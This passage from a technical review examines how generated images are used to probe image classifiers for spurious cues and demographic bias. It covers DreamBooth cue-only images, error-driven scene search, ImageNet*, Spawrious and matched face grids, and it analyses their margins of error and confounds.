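(The 98.00 must be a slip, since 73 images out of 75 would give 97.33 and 74 would give 98.67.)

Across all six classes and four classifiers, spurious accuracy averages 88.25 per cent for the generated images and 69.1 per cent for the photographs. The generated images have the higher rate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is "flagpole" on the robust ResNet-50, where the rate is 98.67 per cent for the generated images and 100 per cent for the photographs, a difference of one image. The paper reports rates for each classifier separately but does not give the share of images that misled all four.

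Some of the differences are small enough to be chance. If a share p of n images misleads a classifier, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.6 and n = 75, this is 11 percentage points either way. The difference between two sets of images has a wider margin, because both rates are uncertain:

1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

| Class and classifier | Generated minus photographs, points | Margin, points |
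|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, ResNet-50 V1 | 30.7 | ± 12.9 |
| Hummingbird, ResNet-50 V2 | 22.7 | ± 15.6 |
| Koala, ResNet-50 V1 | 4.0 | ± 16.0 |
| Koala, ResNet-50 V2 | 5.3 | ± 15.9 |
| Koala, robust ResNet-50 | 18.7 | ± 15.5 |
| Koala, ViT-B/16 | 40.0 | ± 14.4 |

On the two standard ResNet-50s, the koala differences amount to only three and four images, too few to show an effect. The hummingbird difference on ResNet-50 V2 exceeds its margin, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because about one of the 24 comparisons would exceed its margin by luck even if the generated images were no more misleading than the photographs. A strict correction for the number of comparisons would exclude the hummingbird difference but keep the 40-point koala difference on the ViT. The robust ResNet-50 shows no clear difference for hummingbird or gondola, because the photographs already misled it more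 than 93 per cent of the time.

Generating more images would easily reduce these margins. At a rate of 60 per cent, the margin for a single rate falls to 5 percentage points with about 370 images and to 3 with about 1,025. But the formula covers only the variation between images from the same fine-tuned generator. Training on six other references, or again on the same six, might give a generator with quite different rates, and MaungMaung and colleagues do not report how much the rates vary in either case.

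### Where the increase comes from

MaungMaung and colleagues repeated the test with simpler versions of the method and with other values of κ to see which part of the method mattered. The mean spurious accuracies were as follows.

| Images | Mean spurious accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 69.1 |
| Standard DreamBooth | 69.06 |
| DreamBooth with trained text encoder | 91.17 |
| The same, with L_sim at κ = 0.5 | 83.61 |
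| The same, with L_sim at κ = 0.8 | 93.83 |
| The same, with L_sim at κ = 1 | 88.25 |

Images from standard DreamBooth misled the classifiers almost exactly as often as the photographs did. Training the text encoder raised the average rate by 22 points, and adding the new loss then lowered it at two of the three weights. The main results use one of those two weights, κ = 1, so the same procedure without the new loss would have given a higher average.

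Only κ = 0.8 improved on the version without the loss, by 2.7 points. Each average covers 450 images and four classifiers. The margin of error for a difference between two such averages is about 2 to 4 points, depending on how often the same images mislead different classifiers. The improvement could therefore be due to chance, especially since 0.8 was the best of three values tried on the classifiers used for the test.

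The averages also follow no clear trend. The mean is 91 at κ = 0, 84 at κ = 0.5, 94 at κ = 0.8 and 88 at κ = 1. If the software computed L_sim exactly as printed, κ would have had no effect, and the whole ten-point spread would come from differences between training runs. Nothing in the paper rules this out.

Koala probably accounts for nearly all of the advantage of κ = 0.8 over κ = 1. MaungMaung and colleagues found 0.8 better for freight car, gondola and koala, and 1 better for the other three classes. But gondola had already reached 100 per cent on every classifier at κ = 1, so it could not improve, and freight car had averaged 97.7 per cent, so it could add very little. If the other three classes did no better at 0.8, the overall mean can reach 93.83 per cent only if koala rose from 63 per cent to at least 94. That rise, after a small change in κ, is much larger than the sampling error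 for 75 images. MaungMaung and colleagues recommend choosing κ separately for each class, but doing so on the test classifiers would also favour runs that scored well by chance.

The gain from training the text encoder is too large to be sampling error. The training may help the generator learn the cue, or it may help it reproduce the six photographs. Hugging Face warns that DreamBooth overfits easily, and Ruiz and colleagues saw outputs that resembled the training photographs, especially when the prompt described a setting like the original one. The six photographs were chosen because they had misled all four classifiers, so a generator that merely copied them would score 100 per cent throughout. The gondola results are consistent with copying, but a strong cue could also produce them. The koala results show that the generator was not simply copying in that class.

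MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but do not measure how close the generated images are to the references. A tester could compare each one with its nearest reference and discard near-copies, since otherwise 75 images might represent little more than six scenes.

### What a higher spurious accuracy means

An image set that misleads classifiers more often is a stronger test of the cue, but it does not give a better estimate of how often the cue misleads a classifier in use. That estimate requires images like those the classifier will receive. Suppose a garden camera takes 1,000 pictures of empty feeders and its classifier labels 200 of them "hummingbird". If someone fine-tunes a generator on six of the 200 and the new images mislead the classifier 90 per cent of the time, the error rate on empty feeders in the garden is still 20 per cent. The photographs in Spurious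 ImageNet were also selected for misleading classifiers, so they do not estimate the error rate in use either. The rise from 69 to 88 per cent therefore does not mean that the photographs gave too low an estimate of the problem.

A strong probe is useful for finding out whether a cue can mislead a classifier at all, and for testing a repair. If a developer retrains a classifier and its spurious accuracy on the generated flowers falls from 98 to 20 per cent, the retraining has substantially changed how it handles those images. Low spurious accuracy is also more reassuring on a strong probe than on a weak one.

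A probe that is too strong makes classifiers harder to compare. The gondola photographs misled the four classifiers at rates between 49 and 99 per cent, but the generated images misled all four every time, which hid the differences between them. Generated images can also change the ranking. Averaged over the six classes, the ViT had the lowest spurious accuracy on photographs, at 58 per cent, and the highest on generated images, at 92 per cent. ResNet-50 V2 rose from 69 to 83 per cent, which was the lowest of the four on generated images.

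The choice of references may explain part of this reversal. Only 25 of the 75 hummingbird photographs misled the ViT, and all six references had to come from those 25. For the robust ResNet-50, 70 qualified. The references were therefore much less typical of the photographs for the ViT, and images modelled on them would probably raise its rate the most.

All of these rates depend on the assumption that the generated images lack the class object. Two people had checked this for the photographs. MaungMaung and colleagues looked through their generated images and mention visual artefacts, but they do not say how many images, if any, contained the object. This omission matters most for gondola, whose cue is houses beside a canal, because a generator that associates Venetian canals with gondolas might well add one, and "gondola" would then be the correct answer. An object detector could help find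 such images, as it did for Augustin and colleagues.

The study also has no generated comparison set without the cue. Random errors are unlikely to explain the high rates, since a classifier with 1,000 labels would rarely choose "hummingbird" by chance. But it might also give that label to ordinary generated flowers fairly often, in which case the fine-tuning would explain less of the high rates. The prior images could serve as a first comparison, since they come from the original generator and a prompt that differs only in lacking [V]. Comparing their spurious accuracy with that of the fine-tuned generator's images would show how much [V] adds to the effect of the noun alone.

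### Later work with other generators

No later study appears to have repeated this fine-tuning method with a newer generator, and the closest work differs in technique or purpose. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) generate images to retrain a classifier, not to test one. They use textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent a new word. Their new word describes the class object instead of the cue, and they combine the object with elements from other classes to break up the usual pairings. They then remove badly composed images using the original classifier's predictions and measures of which image regions influenced those predictions.

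Yang and colleagues generated pictures from written descriptions, using a newer version of Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning it. Some of the pictures are in effect cue-only images, such as one of a person walking with ski poles but not skiing. People checked that each picture matched its description and edited the description where necessary. All 15 models tested were more accurate on the generated pictures than on the original photographs that had suggested the cues. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right 50 per cent of the time on the generated pictures and 29 per cent on the originals.

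The generated images in that study were therefore a weaker probe than the photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because pictures built from a few extracted attributes are simpler than the photographs. The choice of photographs probably contributed too, since they started from ones that GPT-4o got wrong. MaungMaung and colleagues also started from photographs that had misled their classifiers, but they trained the generator on those photographs, which could carry over misleading details that a written description leaves out.

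## Generated scenes that put the object in new surroundings

The tester can also generate images that include the class object, unlike cue-only images, but place it in surroundings that are rare in the training photographs. The tester then records how often the classifier still recognises the object. A prompt such as "a photo of a plate in the grass" is enough to generate such an image, but the tester has to choose which surroundings to try and make sure that nothing else in the picture changes with them.

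### Searching for scenes that cause errors

Wiles and colleagues used the classifier's own errors to choose the surroundings. They tested a ResNet-50 on images from Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model made by Google. For flies, the search went as follows:

1. Generate images from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier is wrong.
2. Sort the misclassified images by predicted label, such as "bee", and group similar ones.
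3. Describe each group with Flamingo, a captioning model. The caption has to begin with the original prompt, so it always names the class.
4. Generate new images from the caption and measure the error rate again.
5. Shorten the caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives.

One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. After the last step, only "it is on a flower" remained.

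Let y be the true class, z a description and f(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x. The search looks for a z that satisfies

P( f(x) ≠ y | y, z ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | y ).

The left side is the error rate on images generated from the class and the description, and the right side is the error rate on images generated from the class alone. To study a particular confusion, Wiles and colleagues replaced f(x) ≠ y with f(x) = ȳ, where ȳ is a chosen wrong label. They counted an error only if the classifier's top three labels included neither the right class nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in families.

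| Class | Chosen wrong label | Added description | Any error, per cent | Chosen wrong label, per cent | Rise in chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | On a flower | 0.48 to 4.11 | 0.0014 to 0.72 | 497-fold |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | In a net | 0.93 to 6.31 | 0.00047 to 1.73 | 3,721-fold |
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | Green background | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.00022 to 0.0032 | 14-fold |

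The 497-fold rise is strong evidence that the flower affects this confusion. Wiles and colleagues generated images of each kind until the classifier had labelled 20 of them "bee", which took about 1.4 million plain images but only 2,800 with a flower. With 20 errors of each kind, the true rise probably lies between 270-fold and 920-fold (95 per cent confidence interval).

The absolute rate shows how much the confusion matters in practice. Of 10,000 generated flies on flowers, the classifier would label about 72 "bee". It would make about 363 more errors of all kinds than on plain images, so most of the additional errors involve other labels. A smaller ratio can mean a much more serious problem. When Wiles and colleagues added "it is parked in the snow" to a prompt for a jeep, the share of jeeps labelled "snowplow" rose only 59-fold, but it went from 0.30 to 17.86 per cent. (That figure equals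 5 in 28, so it may rest on very few images.)

A low rate here also isn't evidence of how the classifier labels images that contain only the cue. The fly counts against "bee", so the same classifier might give that label far more often to a flower alone.

The error rates also don't carry over directly to photographs. The classifier got 8 per cent of flies wrong on ImageNet's test photographs, against 0.48 per cent on the plain generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples of each class.

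The search finds failures of any kind, including some that don't involve a spurious cue. The classifier labelled many more robins "hummingbird" when the prompt added that the robin was flying, but flying is not part of the bird's surroundings. A net looks rather like a chainlink fence, and when shown a crayfish in a net, a classifier that can give only one label may have labelled the net instead of the crayfish.

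The search can also miss stronger cues, because it starts from errors on plain images. For Persian cats, it identified a green background as a cue. When Wiles and colleagues themselves tried a cat walking in the snow, the rate of "snow leopard" errors was 0.016 per cent, five times as high, and errors of all kinds reached 8.15 per cent. Plain prompts presumably produced too few cats in snow for the search to find this cue.

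Some of the images labelled "bee" may really show bees. Bees often appear on flowers, so a generator asked for a fly on a flower might occasionally draw a bee, and the classifier would then be right. The generator's rate of wrong objects, 1.45 per cent, is twice the 0.72 per cent of flies labelled "bee", and it counts only objects from a different WordNet family. Across the 2,000 images that Wiles and colleagues checked, 3.95 per cent did not show the right class. A tester can check for this error by inspecting only the 20 images labelled "bee". Wiles and colleagues also saw the confusion with other generators and in photographs from a web search, so a fault peculiar to Imagen is less likely.

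The surplus of blue crayfish (9 per cent of the generated ones, against 0.01 per cent in nature) raises a different problem. An overall error rate is an average over the variants v of a class,

r = Σᵥ p(v) · r(v),

where p(v) is the share of images that show the variant and r(v) is the error rate on it. If a classifier failed on a tenth of blue crayfish and on no others, its error rate would be 0.9 per cent on the generated images and 0.001 per cent in nature. Even if every image is correct, the average can be wrong by a factor of 900.

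In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) started from misclassified photographs instead. They asked ChatGPT for backgrounds in which each class is uncommon, such as a desert or a cave for a sea lion, and used CLIP to pick the one that best matched each photograph. They then generated images of the class in the backgrounds chosen most often, mainly to retrain the classifier. CLIP has to pick from the list, so it assigns an uncommon background even to a photograph that the classifier got wrong for some other reason. Comparing error rates with and without the background, as Wiles and colleagues did, would expose such cases.

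### The plates in the grass

Even a very large fall in accuracy may have a different cause from the one the tester had in mind. Vendrow and colleagues wanted to test how well an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognises plates in the grass. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier recognised only 2 per cent of the plates in the generated images.

Nearly all of these plates on grass were empty, unlike those in ImageNet, so the missing food may partly explain why the classifier could hardly recognise them. Vendrow and colleagues therefore generated plates that looked more like those in ImageNet, and varied the food and the background separately.

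| Generated plates | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, in the grass | 2 |
| Matched to ImageNet | 90 |
| Matched to ImageNet, in the grass | 75 |
| Matched to ImageNet, empty | 6 |

Grass lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and removing the food lowered it by 84. The classifier relies heavily on food, which is a spurious cue. A developer who trusted the grass result might have collected hundreds of photographs of picnic plates on grass, but most would have included food, so the classifier would still have relied on it.

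Vendrow and colleagues then photographed a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They showed the classifier's label for each photograph and took the results as confirmation that the classifier had failed because the plate was empty. They report no error rates for the photographs, so this checks the explanation but doesn't estimate how large the effects of missing food and surroundings are for real plates.

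A simpler comparison would also have revealed the problem. Accuracy on the plain-prompt plates was low whatever setting the prompt named, so it would also have been low on plates generated from the same plain prompt with the grass left out. Someone who compared the test images with ImageNet photographs instead would have attributed the whole difference in accuracy to the grass. The comparison set therefore has to come from the same generator and the same form of prompt as the test images.

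### Matching the generator to the dataset

To make the matched plates, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns the numbers for a new word and leaves the generator unchanged. For each class c, it searches for the numbers v that best reproduce the training photographs of that class:

v_c = the v that minimises E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y(v))‖².

This is the loss L_ref from the previous section, with y(v) a prompt that contains the new word. DreamBooth reduces it by adjusting the generator's weights, while textual inversion adjusts only v. Vendrow and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps per class to produce 1,000 new words, one for each ImageNet class. They call the system ImageNet*. A user can put one of these words into an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a [plate word] in the grass".

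The new word can convey details that the class name does not, such as which subspecies of wolf appears in ImageNet. It also makes the generated plates more likely to still hold food when the setting changes.

However, a word learned from a class's training photographs may also capture the spurious cues in them. Images generated with a learned word for "hummingbird", for example, could well include a feeder. This is useful to a tester who wants to change the weather and keep everything else as it was in training, but unhelpful to one who wants to remove the feeder, because the prompt may not override the association.

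### Filtering out failed images

Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard images in which the object or the new setting was missing. They compared each image with two captions, one for the class ("a photo of a dog") and one for the setting ("a photo on the beach"), and kept the image only if each similarity score passed its threshold. They set the class threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores for real ImageNet photographs of that class. For the setting threshold, they looked at a few images at several score levels and chose the lowest level at which every image showed the setting.

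The share of images that passed both tests was 92.6 per cent with no special setting, 80.3 per cent in the grass, 48.3 per cent in the rain and 29.9 per cent when the prompt asked for a person as well as the object. Paid workers who looked through grids of images found both the object and the setting more often in the generated images than in those from a Bing search. Filtering improved the results further.

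Filtering the generated images with CLIP can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. CLIP is more likely to reject images in which the object is small or partly hidden, and other classifiers are most likely to fail on those same images. Suppose 100 images all show a dog in fog, and a classifier recognises 74 of them. If CLIP keeps the 60 clearest and the classifier gets 54 of those right, its measured accuracy is 90 per cent instead of 74.

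CLIP may itself rely on the surroundings. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested how well it tells waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of water or land. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, CLIP was right only 31.5 per cent of the time. The unusual categories may explain part of this, but a filter that recognises objects less well in unexpected places would reject many of the images the tester most needs.

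Vendrow and colleagues used the filtered images to test a wide range of classifiers on 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, colour, style or what appears alongside the object. They left out classes with fewer than five images after filtering and computed the baseline accuracy from the remaining classes, so that the averages for changed and unchanged images covered the same objects. For each change they report the average fall in accuracy and a slope. The slope is how many points higher a classifier's accuracy on the changed images tends to be for each additional point of accuracy on the unchanged ones.

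Placing objects "in the water" and using "studio lighting" reduced accuracy by similar amounts on average, but the slope, which can only be measured by testing several classifiers, was higher for water. Background changes generally had higher slopes than lighting changes. Classifiers that do better on ordinary images therefore also tend to do better with new backgrounds, but their advantage is smaller under new lighting.

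### Building the correlation into the training images

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images for both training and testing, with a correlation of known strength, whereas the correlations in ImageNet's training set are whatever the photographers and collectors happened to produce. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, with prompts that also varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day. Because the generator sometimes left out the dog, they captioned every image with a second model and kept only those whose captions contained important words such as "dog".

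In the simpler design, each breed has its own usual background in training and takes over another breed's background in the test. The hard version has these pairings:

| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Each breed appears against its usual background in 97 per cent of its images in one part of the training set and 87 per cent in the other. The remaining images show the dog on a beach, whatever its breed. A training method can use the difference between the two parts to detect that the background is not a reliable guide to the breed.

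A classifier that looked only at the background would score 94 per cent on new images with the training pairings and zero on the test images. The 94 per cent assumes that the two parts are equally large, so that the classifier is right on the 92 per cent of images with a usual background and, by guessing, on a quarter of the beach images.

The classifiers that Lynch and colleagues trained scored 98 to 99 per cent on images with the training pairings, so they must have learned something about the dogs too. On the test images, a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way scored 71.3 per cent. Its errors were consistent with reliance on the background. For instance, it most often mistook dachshunds on snow for Labradors, the breed usually shown on snow in training. Each test background had appeared in training with another breed, so none was new to the network.

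In the second design, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow in training, and Labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts, then the two pairs swap backgrounds in the test. The background only narrows the choice to two breeds, so a classifier that used nothing else would score just 50 per cent even on the training pairings. The background still causes many errors. The standard ResNet-50 scored 58.7 per cent on this test, and the best of five methods designed to reduce such errors scored 68.9 per cent.

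Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard versions by testing combinations on a standard classifier, and they do not explain why some are harder. The order of difficulty does not hold for every network, since in the second design the ResNet-50 did worse on the medium version (53.1 per cent) than on the hard one.

The two sets of images come from the same generator, so a general difference between photographs and generated images cannot explain the fall in accuracy. This is an advantage over testing an ImageNet classifier on generated pictures. However, Spawrious measures how readily a training method picks up a cue that the experimenters planted, not which cues an existing classifier uses. Researchers still use it to compare training methods. Roder and Schweighofer, for example, used it to test one that pastes objects onto other images' backgrounds.

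The breed labels come from the prompts, and the word "dog" in a caption does not confirm the breed. If the generator drew some of the Labradors in the snow as huskies, those images would be mislabeled, and the rate of label errors would vary with the background.

### The generator's own associations

Generators learn associations, such as the one between polar bears and snow, from the captioned photographs they are trained on. According to Huberman and colleagues, these associations make a prompt fail when the generator associates concept A (a polar bear) with C (snow), but the prompt combines A with a concept B (a desert) that is incompatible with C.

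They looked for the cause in the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each region of the image. For the prompt "a howling wolf", "howling" influenced both the wolf's mouth and the moon. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both influenced the region around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the woman held a pen.

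Such failures are common in unusual scenes. Huberman and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well images matched their prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX, a recent generator, averaged 93 on simple prompts, 79 on a set of 500 prompts that defy common sense, and 44 on 100 especially difficult prompts from that set. It also tended to draw improbable scenes as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photorealistic image. A tester who compared ordinary scenes with improbable ones could then be comparing photographs with cartoons, which is another confounding shift.

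These failures can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy falls from 90 per cent in the usual setting to 75 per cent in a new one. If the generator draws the usual setting in four images out of ten, measured accuracy will be 0.6 · 75 + 0.4 · 90 = 81 per cent, which understates the drop. If it draws the new setting correctly but leaves out the object in one image out of ten, measured accuracy will be 0.9 · 75 = 67.5 per cent, which overstates it.

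Using a generator as a classifier gives further evidence that generators tie objects to their surroundings. The method adds noise to a photograph and chooses the class whose prompt lets the generator predict that noise most accurately. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), such a classifier depended on the background far more than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, did. With the background removed, OpenCLIP was right 97.1 per cent of the time, about as often as on the original pictures. The diffusion classifier was right only 81.3 per cent of the time, less often than on the originals. The scoring rule may exaggerate the problem, because it adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background counts for more than a small object.

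One remedy is to change the prompt partway through generating the image. To generate a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, Huberman and colleagues began with a prompt for a dog and a bird, which the model does not tend to show at night, and switched to the real prompt once the daytime layout was in place. Substitutions like this, proposed by a language model, raised the average score on the difficult prompts from 44 to 62, though many images still failed. If a tester used this method only for the unusual scenes, those images would also differ from the comparison images in how they were generated.

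Retraining the generator is another option. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune an existing model so that combinations that are rare in its training data have more influence. For a label and an accompanying attribute, they estimate the weight

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute).

If camels appear in 1 per cent of all pictures but in 0.1 per cent of snow scenes, a camel in snow has a weight of 10. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict

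ε̂_base + η · w · (ε − ε̂_base)

instead of the true noise ε, where ε̂_base is the original model's prediction and η is a step size. Where the original model is wrong about a rare combination, the large weight makes the correction larger. But their proof that the error will fall requires η · w to stay below 2. With η = 1 they capped the weights at 1.9, so the camel in snow would count for much less than its calculated 10.

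The correction reduced the typical distance between generated and true data for rare combinations from 4.79 to 3.66 on a synthetic spiral in ten dimensions. It made little difference on a simpler synthetic set, where the original model was already good. Sakurai and Yamanishi also used it on law-school records and numerical representations of text, but not on images. The correction requires a label for every attribute that matters, which large collections of captioned photographs lack, and it assumes that every combination has some chance of occurring in the training data.

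Sakurai and Yamanishi's experiments also cast doubt on raising the guidance scale, a common way to make a generator follow its prompt. Guidance brought the output closer to the true data on the spiral, but on the simpler set it roughly doubled the distance, from 0.73 to 1.56. They attribute the increase to guidance pulling the output towards combinations that are common in training. If image generators behave the same way, stronger guidance could make unusual scenes harder to obtain.

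A tester can avoid redrawing the object by generating only the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) masks the object in a real photograph and uses FLUX.1-Fill, a generator that fills in missing parts of an image, to paint a new background around it. Each bird in Waterbirds appears in four new settings, including a misty lake and a forest floor. These images are for training, but the same procedure could produce test images in which the bird cannot vanish or change species. The tester would still have to check that the generator had not painted a second bird into the background.

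## Matched images that differ in one attribute

Matched images are meant to differ in only one chosen attribute, whereas painting a new background behind a photographed bird replaces everything in the picture except the bird. A tester might compare the same face with short hair and with long hair, or the same dog sled pulled by two different breeds. If the classifier's answer changes, the attribute must be the cause, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

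### Why matching supports a causal conclusion

Let eᵢ(1) be 1 if the classifier gets image i wrong when the attribute is present and 0 if it gets it right, and let eᵢ(0) be the same for the image without the attribute. Over N images, the average effect of the attribute on errors is

effect = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ eᵢ(1) − eᵢ(0) ].

A collected photograph shows a person either with an attribute, such as a particular hairstyle, or without it. A tester who has only photographs must compare people who have the attribute with other people who lack it, so the difference in error rates also includes the effects of all other differences between the groups. A matched pair shows the same person with and without the attribute. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of comparison observational and the second experimental.

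The argument holds only if the edit changes a single attribute. If lengthening a man's hair also gives him a beard, the formula returns the combined effect of hair and beard, and averaging over more images does not separate them.

### Grids of generated faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, using portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. The systems made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. To find out whether skin colour was the cause, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face.

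They first generated 5,000 random faces and had people rate each one for attributes such as hair length and perceived gender. For each attribute j, they then fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the numbers inside the generator:

scoreⱼ = nⱼ · z + bⱼ.

Moving z in the direction nⱼ raises the predicted score for attribute j, but it can change other scores too. Suppose, with only two numbers, that the hair direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of (1, 0) raises the hair score by 1 and also the gender score by 0.6. A step of (1, −0.75) still raises the hair score by 1, but the gender score changes by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The general rule is to replace each nⱼ by a direction vⱼ that is at right angles to all the other attributes' directions:

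vⱼ · nₖ = 0 for every k ≠ j.

Before this correction, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine. Afterwards, the effect was much less apparent. The correction covers only attributes that people have rated, and how well it works depends on how accurately the linear models describe the generator.

The main experiment used 1,000 grids of eight faces each. The faces in each grid cover every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Age varied between grids, and the annotators recorded it.

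Balakrishnan and colleagues checked the edits by having five people rate every image on each of eight scales: perceived gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked. Including ratings of the first 5,000 faces, they collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. Where the raters disagreed with the generator's setting, the analysis used the raters' judgement. In one grid, for instance, a face intended as female looked male to the raters, so it was analysed as male.

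The group then discarded images that looked fake or fell between two categories, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. It later removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335. Many grids probably lost some of their faces, so the analysis compares groups of similar faces rather than strict pairs.

### Adjusting for the changes that remain

Because people had rated the unintended changes as well, a regression could adjust for them. Let p be the probability that the classifier gets an image wrong, and let each xⱼ be 1 if the image has a certain attribute level, such as "beard" or "short hair", and 0 otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues used 17 such variables and fitted

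log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ xⱼ.

The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error when attribute j changes and the other rated attributes stay the same. A coefficient of 0.69, for example, doubles the odds, which would raise an error rate of 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

They name three conditions for reading βⱼ as a causal effect: the formula must fit the data reasonably well, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes that xⱼ itself influences. The third condition is easy to break. If the generator adds a beard whenever it lengthens a man's hair, the regression should include beards, because the beard is an unintended side effect. But changing a face from female to male also makes a beard more likely, and beards are part of how people recognise men. If the formula includes beards and makeup, the gender coefficient leaves out any effect that gender has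 through them.

### Why the portraits gave a different answer

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers because commercial systems can change without notice. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, perceived gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age all affected the error rate, but skin colour had a negligible effect. The classifiers misclassified women with short hair more often than women with longer hair, whatever their skin colour.

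The likely explanation is that almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair. To use invented numbers, suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of short-haired women and 2 per cent of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 60 per cent of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair, their error rate will be 0.6 · 20 + 0.4 · 2 = 12.8 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the light-skinned women do, their error rate will be 0.05 · 20 + 0.95 · 2 = 2.9 per cent. The classifier would misclassify dark-skinned women at more than four times the rate of light-skinned women without using skin colour.

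The two results suggest different ways to fix the training set. The portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women, whereas the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour. The portrait result still holds, because dark-skinned women in that population were misclassified more often, whatever the cause.

The finding that skin colour hardly matters is less secure than the finding that hair length matters. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the portraits, and so hide an effect of skin colour. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

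They also argue that effects measured this way are properties of the classifier and hold for any population, but their own results limit that claim. Hair length affected errors on women but hardly on men, so its average effect depends on the proportion of women in the test. The result for men is also uncertain, because images with longer hair often had an added beard too, which may have made those faces easier to classify.

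### Pairs of faces for testing face recognition

A face-recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. Generated faces have no true identity, so a test that uses them needs another source of correct answers. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used human judgements in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*.

Liang and colleagues generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied each version's pose, lighting, age and expression, one at a time, to obtain 17 pictures of what should be the same person. This gave 10,200 faces, which they combined into 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair. To set the correct answer, the researchers dropped the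 two highest and two lowest scores, averaged the other five and applied a threshold. Including ratings of single images, they collected 555,000 annotations.

A recognition system can reject two pictures of one person (a false non-match) or accept pictures of two people as one (a false match). A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so Liang and colleagues compared the two error rates over a range of thresholds. All three publicly available models they tested had their lowest errors on White faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. When pose varied, one model did markedly worse on Black women. Differences between groups were smaller when lighting varied.

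These results are compatible with the negligible effect of skin colour on gender classification, because the task is different and the edits changed racial appearance as a whole instead of only skin tone. But Liang and colleagues found their directions for race and gender using 100,000 faces labelled by a classifier, and brought in people only afterwards, so the classifier's own biases could have entered the edits. In the earlier study, Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate the faces used to find the directions.

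The generator may also draw some groups with less variety. Two Black faces meant to show different people might then look more alike than two such White faces, and false matches would rise because of the generator rather than the recognition model. The human judgements are a partial check, since they showed no statistical difference between groups in how similar the pairs looked. However, people tend to recognise faces from their own group better, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

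### Editing photographs through their captions

Face grids need a generator that specialises in faces and hundreds of thousands of ratings. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the procedure for ordinary photographs:

1. A captioning model describes a test photograph.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture (a sculpture instead of a photo, for example).
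3. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to fit the new caption.
4. The classifier labels both versions.

Generating an image from the new caption alone would produce a different scene, so LANCE first runs the generator in reverse to find noise from which the original caption reproduces the photograph. It then generates from that noise with the new caption, reusing the original's attention maps for some steps to keep most of the layout in place.

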